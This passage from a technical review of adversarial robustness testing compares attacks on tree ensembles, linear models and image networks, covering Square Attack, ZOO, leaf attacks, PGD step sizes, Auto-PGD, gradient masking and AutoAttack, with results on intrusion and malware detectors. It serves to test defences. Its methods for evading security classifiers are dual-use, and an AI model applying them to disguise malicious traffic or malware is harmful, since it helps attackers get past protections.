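The study also suggests that ZOO works better on datasets with fewer columns, because it lowered the random forest's RI to 0.679 on NF-ToN-IoT, which has only ten. HIKARI-2021 counts against this, because it has 83 columns and the random forest's RI under ZOO was even lower, at 0.654. The UNSW-NB15 result is inconclusive because the study reports it as 0.806 in its main table and 0.949 in its discussion.

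### Square Attack's random search

Square Attack does not estimate a gradient. In its L∞ form, it works as follows.

1. Start from an altered input within the budget.
2. Pick a random group of input values and propose a new change for them, at the edge of the budget.
3. Query the model, and keep the proposal if it raises the loss.
4. Repeat until the label flips or the queries run out, changing fewer values at a time as the search goes on.

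On images, the attack changes a square of neighbouring pixels, which gives it its name. Columns in a table have no such neighbours, so on tabular data the attack is in effect a random search over groups of columns. Rajhans and Khawarev allowed 150 queries and set the initial share of values to change at one half.

In the one-split example, a proposal moves x from 0.30 to either 0 or 0.60. Half the proposals therefore cross the threshold, and the chance that ten in a row miss it is about 0.1%. In an ensemble, one crossing may not flip the label, but the attack keeps any crossing that raises the loss and adds others to it.

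The large moves can skip over narrow adversarial regions. If the wrong label applied only between x = 0.50 and x = 0.55, a jump to 0.60 would miss it. A high RI under Square Attack may therefore mean only that the adversarial regions are narrow.

ZOO's failure can also distort the evaluation of a defence. Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on the phishing data after adding examples altered by Square Attack, equal to 25% of the training set. Its RI rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. A tester using only ZOO would have concluded that the defence made the model weaker. The rise under Square Attack may overstate the defence's benefit, since the model had trained against that attack. On UNSW-NB15, however, XGBoost also improved by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which was not used in training.

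### How far to trust the numbers

The main table comes from single runs, but Rajhans and Khawarev repeated the comparison of ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost with five random seeds. The mean gap in RI was between 0.534 and 0.575 on the four data tables, with standard deviations of at most 0.035, so the gap is much too large and stable to be due to chance.

Smaller differences are less certain. ZOO and Square Attack ran on 300 test records per model and HopSkipJump on 120. For an accuracy near one half, sampling error alone is about ±6 percentage points with 300 records and ±9 with 120. The random forest's accuracies on phishing data, 0.805 under HopSkipJump and 0.793 under Square Attack, are therefore too close to distinguish.

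The attacks also made different numbers of queries. At its standard setting of 20 steps, ZOO made 20(d + 1) queries at each budget, which is 980 on the phishing data against Square Attack's 150. ZOO did worse despite making more queries, which strengthens the case against it. HopSkipJump ran for only eight iterations with 20 samples each, which is very few for a table with dozens of columns, so its higher RIs are weak evidence of how well it could perform with more queries.

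None of the attacks had to produce a valid record. In real traffic, packet counts limit byte counts, but the attacks changed each column independently. An attacker who has to respect such limits has fewer options, so the models may be harder to fool in practice than these results suggest. It also matters which class the models misclassify. On NF-ToN-IoT, which had equal numbers of benign and malicious connections, accuracy under Square Attack ended near one half. The attack may have disguised almost all the malicious connections and left the benign ones alone, or the reverse. The RI would be the same in both cases, but only the first would help an intruder.

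### Moving between combinations of leaves

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack for a tester who has the whole ensemble. The attack uses the ensemble's structure without solving the exact problem. Every input lands in one leaf of each tree, and the attack represents the input by the list of those leaves. All inputs with the same list get the same output, so the attack moves from list to list instead of taking small steps through the input space.

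It starts from an input that already has the wrong label and works back towards the original:

1. Find the trees whose thresholds stop the current input from moving closer to the original.
2. For each of these trees, list the other leaves that are compatible with the current leaves of all the remaining trees.
3. For each new combination, find its closest point to the original.
4. Among the combinations that still give the wrong label, move to the closest, and stop when none is closer than the current one.

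Changing one leaf can change several input values at once, which helps the attack avoid getting stuck. In Zhang and colleagues' illustration, the current input lies in a region where the first value is at most 3 and the second at most 2. If only one value exceeds its limit, the input is no longer misclassified, so a search that changes one value at a time gets stuck there. The leaf attack can still get stuck elsewhere, so they run it from 20 random starting points and add random jumps.

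They compared it with the mixed integer attack of Kantchelian and colleagues, using a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 that classified handwritten digits as 2 or 6. The table gives averages over 500 images. Cube is a random search similar to Square Attack.

| Attack | Mean L∞ change found | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed integer (exact) | 0.065 | 28.7 s |
| Leaf attack | 0.097 | 0.22 s |
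| Cube | 0.143 | 2.4 s |
| HopSkipJump | 0.277 | 1.2 s |

HopSkipJump's average change was more than four times the true minimum. On a larger model, trained on a physics dataset called HIGGS, the exact attack took 52 minutes per input and the leaf attack took 0.036 seconds. Both had an average distance of 0.004 after rounding. The leaf attack was also close to exact on random forests. On a forest of 1,000 trees for the 2s and 6s, its average L∞ change was 0.130, compared with a true minimum of 0.121.

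Random search did not always beat HopSkipJump. For a four-tree ensemble on a small breast cancer dataset with ten input values, the true average distance was 0.222. HopSkipJump found 0.256, while Cube, the random search attack, found 0.530.

The digit results also show that a weak attack can understate the benefit of a defence. Zhang and colleagues tested trees that others had trained to be robust on the same digits. The exact average distance for these trees was 0.313, nearly five times that of the ordinary trees, but HopSkipJump's average rose only from 0.277 to 0.470. HopSkipJump overstated the robustness of both models.

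### Borrowing gradients from another model

A surrogate attack uses the gradients of a smooth substitute model to build altered inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to query the target while building them. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) explains the success of these attacks through three factors: the size of the target's input gradient, its alignment with the surrogate's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss surface.

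Let g be the input gradient of the target's loss and ĝ that of the surrogate's. In L2, the surrogate attack moves the input a distance ε in the direction of ĝ. If the target's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

Δloss ≈ ε · (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For example, if the target's gradient has length 4 and cos θ is 0.5, a budget of 1 raises the loss by about 2. An attacker with the target's own gradient would raise it by 4. Gradient size therefore limits how much damage any small change can do, and alignment determines how much of that damage the borrowed direction achieves.

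Variability is how much the loss at a given input changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of one training run that the target does not share. Demontis and colleagues tested this on handwritten 8s and 9s and found that simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates usually worked better, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. They warn that gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. For example, their more complex logistic regression had the largest gradients of any model they measured but was not the easiest to fool.

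The formula does not work for a tree ensemble because the gradient is zero, which makes the predicted rise zero and the alignment undefined. Yet attacks computed on most of the surrogates that Demontis and colleagues tried fooled random forests of 30 trees with small L2 changes. In one tree, a split separated the digits at a pixel value of 0.002, and the attack crossed it by raising the pixel from 0 to 0.028. They explain that training picks thresholds from values in the data, so a threshold on a pixel that is nearly always black in one class can lie very close to black. An L2 attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold in many trees.

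Random forests were much harder to fool in Demontis and colleagues' second experiment, on Android malware. Each input value recorded whether an app had some feature, such as a permission, and the attack could add up to 30 features but remove none. They argue that so few changes were unlikely to affect every tree. That explains why changes chosen using a surrogate failed, but searching the forest itself might have found better ones. On digits, Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack fooled trees with tiny L1 changes. The malware result is therefore weak evidence of robustness, though allowing only additions may have made any attack harder.

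### The 6.20% against logistic regression

In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) ran twelve attacks on twelve security classifiers. (A different group developed the leaf attack.) The table shows some of the *CARE* results on CICIDS2017, a network intrusion dataset with 80 features. Each figure is the percentage of altered inputs that evaded the classifier.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | ZOO | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
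|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four deep models | 93–99 | 92–99 | 93–98 | 2–3 | 62–66 | 68–78 |
| Logistic regression | 6.20 | 6.20 | 98.44 | 3.35 | 4.39 | 39.79 |
| Decision tree | – | – | – | 99.74 | 99.74 | 99.74 |
| Random forest | – | – | – | 13.69 | 97.93 | 97.93 |
| XGBoost | – | – | – | 21.96 | 87.86 | 97.67 |

The deep models were a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network and a transformer. DeepFool uses gradients to look for the nearest point on the model's decision boundary. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump use only predicted labels, and they fooled the three tree models over 90% of the time in five of the six cases.

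Zhang and colleagues conclude that logistic regression was the most robust of the models that have gradients. Two more gradient attacks, BIM and Carlini–Wagner, also succeeded on exactly 6.20% of inputs. Since FGSM is exact for a two-class linear model under an L∞ budget, the simplest explanation is that 6.20% is the true vulnerability and the other attacks could not exceed it.

If so, it is true only for the L∞ budget of 0.05 that these four attacks had. DeepFool had an L1 budget of 1 and succeeded on 98.44% of inputs. Both figures can be right, because the L∞ budget can move the score by up to 0.05 × ‖w‖₁ and the L1 budget by up to the largest absolute weight. With 80 equal weights, the L∞ budget could move the score four times as far, but if one weight makes up more than 5% of ‖w‖₁, the L1 budget can move it further. A model with a few dominant weights could therefore resist FGSM and still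 be vulnerable to DeepFool.

The attacks may also have failed for reasons other than the model's robustness. The gradient of logistic regression's loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident, and if a computer rounds it to zero, FGSM and PGD do not move the input. CARE can also recalculate dependent traffic features after an attack to keep the record valid, which could undo part of an otherwise optimal change. A tester can check by dividing each score by ‖w‖₁ and finding the share of inputs that lie within 0.05 of the boundary. If that share is close to 6.20%, the model really is that robust under this budget. If it is much higher, something went wrong with the attacks.

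At least one of the attacks failed on another model. Against a support vector machine, FGSM succeeded on 97.93% of inputs and Carlini–Wagner on 1.55% under the same L∞ budget, so Carlini–Wagner missed altered inputs that existed. Likewise, ZOO's 2–3% success rate against the deep models is about the share of malicious inputs those models missed with no attack, while ZOAda, a related gradient-estimating attack, reached 86–89%. ZOO's near-perfect result on the single decision tree shows that it can work on a step function when its probes reach a threshold.

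The different budgets also make it harder to compare the attacks on trees. Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump had an L1 budget of 1, which let them move a single feature by 1, twenty times as far as ZOO could. Some of their advantage over ZOO may come from this rather than from a better search. The high success rates still show that the trees were vulnerable under the L1 budget, but ranking the attacks fairly would require giving them all the same budget.

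### Choosing an attack for trees and networks

A tester with the full tree ensemble should use the exact solver on as many inputs as time allows and the leaf attack on the rest. Running both on a small sample shows how close the leaf attack's results are to the exact ones. If only scores are available, Square Attack is a better starting point than ZOO, and the tester should keep adding queries until the robust accuracy stops falling. If only labels are available, HopSkipJump is usable, but its failures on trees are weak evidence of robustness. Surrogate attacks take little enough compute to add in every case, and any that succeed against the ensemble are valid evidence of vulnerability.

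Gradient attacks are the natural first choice for a neural network, with Square Attack as a check for gradient masking. Rajhans and Khawarev also tested a small neural network on the phishing data, but they used only FGSM and PGD, reasoning that white-box attacks are strictly stronger. Yet the network's RI was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD, because PGD's step size made it the weaker attack.

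## Step sizes: why an iterative attack can be weaker than a single step

PGD's weaker result on the phishing network is surprising because PGD takes the same kind of step as FGSM and can then correct it in later steps. Rajhans and Khawarev also found PGD weaker than FGSM on UNSW-NB15, using a network of the same design, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Their PGD took ten steps of α = 0.01 at every budget. To find the cause, they kept the ten steps and varied α. On UNSW-NB15, FGSM gave a Robustness Index of 0.713, where a higher index means a weaker attack. PGD gave the values below.

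| Step size α | Farthest reach, 10α | Budgets beyond reach (of 9 above zero) | RI under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.674 |

PGD grew stronger with every increase in α and overtook FGSM between α = 0.02 and α = 0.05. These index values can be compared with each other but not with the study's main results, where FGSM's index on the same network was 0.692. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the discrepancy to a different selection of test records.

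### How far the steps can reach

Each PGD step changes an input value by at most α, and the projection can shorten that move but never lengthen it. After T steps from the original input, no value has moved by more than αT. If αT is smaller than ε, PGD searches only part of the region that the budget allows, while FGSM jumps straight to the edge. To be able to reach the edge, PGD needs

α × T ≥ ε

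With ten steps of 0.01, PGD can reach the edge only at budgets up to 0.10. At larger budgets, the projection changes nothing, so PGD started from the original record produces the same altered record at ε = 0.30 as at ε = 0.10. Its accuracy curve should therefore be flat from 0.10 onwards, which is two-thirds of the range that the index averages over.

The ablation is consistent with this condition. The three step sizes that were too small to reach some of the budgets all gave weaker attacks than FGSM, and the two that could reach every budget gave stronger ones. Going from the smaller of those two (α = 0.05) to the larger (α = 0.10) changed the index by only 0.005.

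Rajhans and Khawarev instead place the problem at small budgets. They argue that at ε = 0.033, ten steps of 0.01 overshoot the budget and the projection keeps the input from reaching the edge. But the projection returns an overshooting value to the edge itself, and four steps in one direction are enough to get there. They also expect PGD to recover at the largest budget because they treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30. The steps add up to 0.10, and PGD falls furthest short at the largest budget.

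They describe the effect as specific to standardised tables, but the condition does not depend on the type of data. The same ten steps would fall equally short on handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, a common budget for MNIST.

They fix this by setting α = ε/T separately for each budget. Tying the step to the budget is sound, but with this choice the steps add up to only ε. With ten steps of ε/10, a value reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all ten, in which case PGD ends where FGSM does. If the sign is opposite in one of the ten steps, the value ends at 0.8ε. With a random start, a value may begin at one edge and have to travel 2ε to reach the other, so a tester who uses random starts should make α × T at least 2ε.

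### Steps that reach far enough and still miss

On a linear model the worst point is always at the edge of the budget, but on a network with a curved loss it can be anywhere within the budget, and long steps can jump over it. Suppose an input is a single value that starts at 0, and the budget ε is 0.30. The network mislabels the input only between 0.11 and 0.17, and the loss is highest at 0.14. A step of 0.10 takes the value to 0.10, where the gradient still points upwards. The next step takes it to 0.20, where the gradient points back down, so the third returns it to 0.10. Ten such steps add up to more than three times the budget but never land on an error. FGSM also fails, because its single step goes straight to 0.30, while steps of 0.03 succeed on the fourth step, at 0.12.

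PGD in L∞ uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps stay the same length even near a peak in the loss, where the gradient shrinks. Steps that used the gradient's full value would get shorter there. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that sign-based steps can fail to converge even on convex problems. It proposes scaling each step by the gradients accumulated so far.

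*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports the same back-and-forth movement in real image networks, usually at the edge of the budget. The gradient step moves the image towards an adversarial example outside the budget, the projection moves it back, and the image alternates between two positions on either side of the best reachable point. Each step of fixed-step PGD without momentum depends only on the current image, so once the attack returns to an earlier point, it repeats the loop forever.

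In one iterative attack on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between the signs of successive gradients settled near 0.7. For vectors of +1s and −1s, the cosine is 1 minus twice the share of entries that differ, so about 15% of the signs, or about 460 of 3,072, flipped from one step to the next.

Doldo and colleagues use these loops to save time by stopping PGD as soon as it revisits a point, which leaves the measured robust accuracy unchanged. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, this cut the number of steps by about 90% or more on eight of twelve networks. On two others it cut less than 2%, because loops rarely formed. A loop means that this run will never succeed, but another starting point or step size still might. In the one-value example, the attack loops between 0.10 and 0.20 and misses the adversarial example between them.

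With α = ε/4, the median successful PGD run took only two or three steps, even though the networks had all been trained to resist attack. Three steps of ε/4 change a pixel by at most 0.75ε, so at least half of the fooled images were misclassified before any pixel had changed by the full ε. Extra steps matter mainly for the minority of images that are harder to fool.

A tester can look for curvature by comparing successive gradients. *SORA* (2026) does this for the first two steps of PGD. If the gradients nearly agree, a single step would do almost as well, and if they diverge, the loss is strongly curved. This comparison helps with choosing a step size, but it is a poor measure of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran a 20-step attack with step size ε/4 on convolutional networks that classify greyscale images of clothing. Networks trained against different attack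 budgets had substantially different robust accuracies, but their gradient agreement and average loss curves were similar. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. The experiment covered only one small architecture.

### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to choose its own step sizes, so the tester sets only the number of steps, N. The L∞ version works as follows.

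1. The first step has size α = 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Wherever the attack starts, this step takes every pixel to an edge, unless the pixel first reaches black or white. From the original image, the result is the FGSM image.
2. Each later step adds momentum. Auto-PGD computes the point z that ordinary PGD would move to, goes 75% of the way there, and adds 25% of its previous move.
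3. At fixed checkpoints, it decides whether to halve α.
4. Whenever it halves α, it goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

In symbols, the update with momentum is

z = Π[ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[ xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) ]

The checkpoints come after 22%, 41%, 57%, 70%, 80%, 87%, 93% and 99% of the steps. Auto-PGD halves α at a checkpoint if either of these is true:

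- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- α stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not risen since then.

With N = 100, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for α to stay at 2ε. The rule about the highest loss detects loops that satisfy the 75% rule. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then falls back to where it started, 75% of the steps raise it, but the attack makes no progress. If Auto-PGD halves α at each of the first seven checkpoints, its last steps have size ε/64. In the one-value example, four halvings would bring α below 0.04, too small to jump over the gap between 0.11 and 0.17.

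The long early steps sample distant parts of the allowed region, and the short later ones refine the best point found. Because the checkpoints are percentages of N, a larger N lengthens both phases. Croce and Hein found that with a larger N the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. Fixed-step PGD did not benefit in this way. When Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes between 2ε and ε/100, the loss soon levelled off at all but the smallest sizes, and those did not reach a higher final loss. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

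A wider experiment compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 image networks that other researchers had trained to resist L∞ attacks. The PGD versions used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. Even the shortest steps could cover a total of 10ε, so all six versions easily met the reach condition, and the comparison tested how well they handled curvature.

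With the usual cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks. With two other losses, it did so on 37 and 35. This was a demanding test because Auto-PGD was compared with whichever version worked best on each network, and a tester would have to run all six to identify it.

Auto-PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, slightly below the 54.84% reached by the best single version, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. Its main advantage is that it avoids a badly chosen step size, since the best fixed step varied from network to network. On most of the networks where Auto-PGD did worse, the best fixed step was 2ε. Steps that long move pixels from one edge of the allowed range to the other, so PGD behaves more like a random search. Croce and Hein take PGD's success on these networks as a sign that the gradients were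 misleading.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes Auto-PGD with the same first step of 2ε and the same step-size halving at checkpoints.

### Later comparisons with fixed steps

Doldo and colleagues dispute Auto-PGD's advantage. On seven CIFAR networks, their PGD with steps of ε/4 found a lower robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on five, and by 7 to 12 percentage points on four of those. Croce and Hein had also attacked one of these four networks at the same budget. Their Auto-PGD reduced its robust accuracy to 61.74%, whereas Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Something probably went wrong with the newer Auto-PGD runs, so the large gaps are weak evidence against the method. On the other three networks, the two attacks were within about 1.2 points of each other, and Auto-PGD was stronger on two.

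In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared attacks more broadly, running 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on image networks, almost entirely with default settings. Each attack could make 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. For every image, they recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found, and they scored each attack by how close it came to those results over the whole range of perturbation budgets. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best result on every image.

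In L∞ on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, BIM (PGD with a fixed step and no random start) scored 94.6%, and single-step FGSM scored 62.9%. On ImageNet, BIM reached 98%, one point above the better implementation of Auto-PGD. Cinà and colleagues note that none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step. Even so, in L∞ a fixed step lowered the score by only a few points, far less than stopping after one step did.

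The choice of software could matter much more. For L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. By default, ART's version restarted from five random points instead of one, so it used up its allowance before it could try smaller budgets. Auto-PGD with default settings can therefore be strong or weak depending on the library, and a test report should give both the library and the settings.

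### Default steps on different input scales

A step size is in the same units as the inputs. With α = 0.01, one step moves a pixel by 1% of its range if pixels run from 0 to 1, but by 0.004% if they run from 0 to 255. In a standardised column, the same step moves the value by a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Foolbox, an open-source attack library, avoids this problem by setting the default step as a fraction of the budget. Its L2 version of PGD takes 50 steps of 0.025ε, which add up to 1.25ε on any scale. The table compares this default with 50 steps of a fixed 0.01. In L2, α is the length of the whole step, and the reach condition is the same.

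| Input scale | L2 budget ε | Foolbox default step | Reach with default steps | Reach with steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 1.25ε | 1.00ε |
| Pixels from 0 to 255 | 127.5 | 3.19 | 1.25ε | 0.004ε |
| Standardised columns | 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.25ε | 0.25ε |

The two pixel rows describe the same budget on the same images. With steps of 0.01, the attack can just reach the edge of the budget in one row but hardly moves in the other, so almost any network would look robust there. The budget in the last row is about enough to shift all 43 columns of UNSW-NB15 by 0.30. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* documents an older version of the library that could search for a suitable ε and step size together while keeping their ratio constant, which also preserves the reach.

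Relative steps solve the problem of scale, but a total step length of 1.25ε is still short for Foolbox's L2 attack, which starts from a random point by default. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all the volume of an L2 ball lies close to its surface, so a point drawn uniformly from the ball is about ε away from the original image, in a direction almost at right angles to the gradient. If the loss is linear, each step then reduces the angle θ between the change and the gradient by about 0.025 sin θ radians. Fifty steps reduce θ from 90° to about 32°, and since cos 32° ≈ 0.85, the attack achieves about 85% of the largest possible rise in loss. A single step of length ε along the gradient from the original image would achieve all of it. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises the iterative attack's share to about 99%.

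Another library, SecML-Torch, has no default budget or step size (*Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd*), so the tester has to choose both. It does limit input values to between 0 and 1 by default, which suits pixels on that scale but not standardised columns, where many values are negative. Clipping a value of −1.2 to 0 changes it by 1.2, which is four times a budget of 0.30. If the clipping comes after the projection, the attack exceeds its budget and the model looks less robust than it is.

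A tester can guard against attacks that are too weak by running both FGSM and PGD on each input and counting a success if either fools the model. The combined result can't be weaker than FGSM alone. If FGSM succeeds on many inputs where PGD fails, the tester should compare α × T with the budget, then try step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε before concluding anything about the model.

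## Re-testing published image defences: gradients that exist but mislead

No step size will make PGD work if the gradient points the wrong way. This can happen even when a network has a gradient for every pixel, either because its developers added something that distorts the gradient or because its outputs are so confident that rounding errors corrupt it.

### How confidence destroys the gradient

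An image network gives each class i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its input gradient is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)·∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ·∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

As p_y approaches 1, every pᵢ for a wrong class approaches 0, so all the weights in this formula shrink together. In exact arithmetic this would not affect an L∞ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits and cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵.

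Suppose a network gives an image the logits 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100, as in the second and third rows below, does not change the network's true robustness.

| Logits | Exact weight on ∇z₁ | Computed weight on ∇z₁ | Computed weight on ∇z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0 | −0.156 | −0.156 | 0.114 |
| 30, 10, 0 | −2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 300, 100, 0 | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0 | 0 |

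In the last row the gradient is zero, so PGD does not move. The middle row is more misleading because p₁ rounds to exactly 1, which removes the term for the correct class but leaves the term for the runner-up. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the correct class's logit three times as fast as the runner-up's and does not affect the third class's logit. The attacker should darken that pixel. The gradient in the first row has the right sign because −0.156 × 3 + 0.114 × 1 is negative. In the middle row only the positive term is left, so PGD brightens the pixel and increases the network's confidence in the correct class.

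This second failure cannot occur in two-class logistic regression. As the model becomes more confident, every entry of its gradient shrinks by the same factor, so any entry that has not rounded to zero has the right sign. If the whole gradient rounds to zero, the tester can read the direction from the weights.

Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment shows the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, PGD was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. In their main evaluation, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% robust accuracy, just below its clean accuracy of 81.30%, while better attacks reduced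 it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had claimed only 43.17%, so they had not been misled, but a tester who relied on cross-entropy would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

### A loss that ignores the scale

Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant changes neither, so the loss in the example is −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0) = −2/3 in all three rows. The loss is positive only when the network misclassifies the image. An older alternative, the Carlini–Wagner loss, uses the numerator alone, which avoids the rounding of probabilities, though extreme scaling could still make it fail.

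On the 43 networks used to compare step sizes, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the estimate by more than five points, far more than Auto-PGD's step-size schedule did.

The DLR loss requires at least three classes, so it is undefined for two-class models such as phishing detectors. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the natural substitute for these models.

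### Three kinds of broken gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause gradient masking, and a remedy for each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They arise when a defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding each pixel to a few levels before classification, or when the arithmetic is numerically unstable. If the rounding step is g and the network is f, the tester computes the output with the real g but treats its slope as 1 when computing the gradient, because g(x) is close to x. This gives the gradient of f at g(x). The method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also works with other smooth approximations of the step. The tester must use the approximation only to compute the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the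 output, the attack either failed completely or became many times less effective. For a tree ensemble, the nearest equivalent is a surrogate attack.

Some defences randomly change the image or the network at each run, which makes the gradients stochastic. Each gradient reflects a single random draw, so a step that works for one draw may fail on the next. The tester therefore averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). This works because the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients.

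Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeatedly processes the image before classifying it, for example by searching for a similar but cleaner image. Differentiating through that loop is like differentiating through an extremely deep network. The tester can instead write the input as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and search over z, so that the gradient no longer passes through the loop.

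Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and broke the seventh partly, leaving 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The attacks stayed within each defence's own perturbation budget, so larger perturbations do not explain the drop in accuracy.

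The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images under their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training can still mask gradients, though. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review and testing tool, describes later work in which TRADES, a well-established version, did so at particular combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

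### AutoAttack

The remedies of Athalye and colleagues require someone to study each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, so they combined four attacks into a suite called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, run against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, run against the same number of classes, which uses gradients of the logits to look for the smallest change that causes an error.
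- Square Attack, the random search described earlier, with 5,000 queries.

Each run of the three gradient attacks has 100 steps. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

They applied the suite to more than 50 models from 35 papers. On 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers reported in all but one case, where it was 0.03 points higher. (The paper's introduction gives two exceptions, apparently for an earlier version of the suite.) The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. The table shows robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 networks, in percent, at budgets of about 8/255.

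| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Fixed prototype for each class | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Controlled level sets (Atzmon) | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
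| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The four attacks give nearly the same result on the first network, but on each of the others at least one attack fails almost completely or by a wide margin. Across all 49 networks, the DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the strongest single attack. The largest shortfalls were 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. A tester who used only one of those three could have mistaken a broken defence for a nearly perfect one.

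The last row also shows that AutoAttack's result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, the network's robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, less than half of AutoAttack's figure.

A verifier proved that one digit network, trained for provable robustness, had a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, so it overstated that network's robustness by at most 0.64 points. Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine digit networks. On Mądry and colleagues' network, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for both versions of Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD's gradient-based search therefore missed some errors, even though repeated PGD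 runs on that network had agreed closely.

For defences with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left out the FAB attack because its altered images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the misclassification. They again found lower robust accuracy than claimed in all nine evaluations, and the gap was more than 10 points in seven of them.

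### Checking whether the attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspicious:

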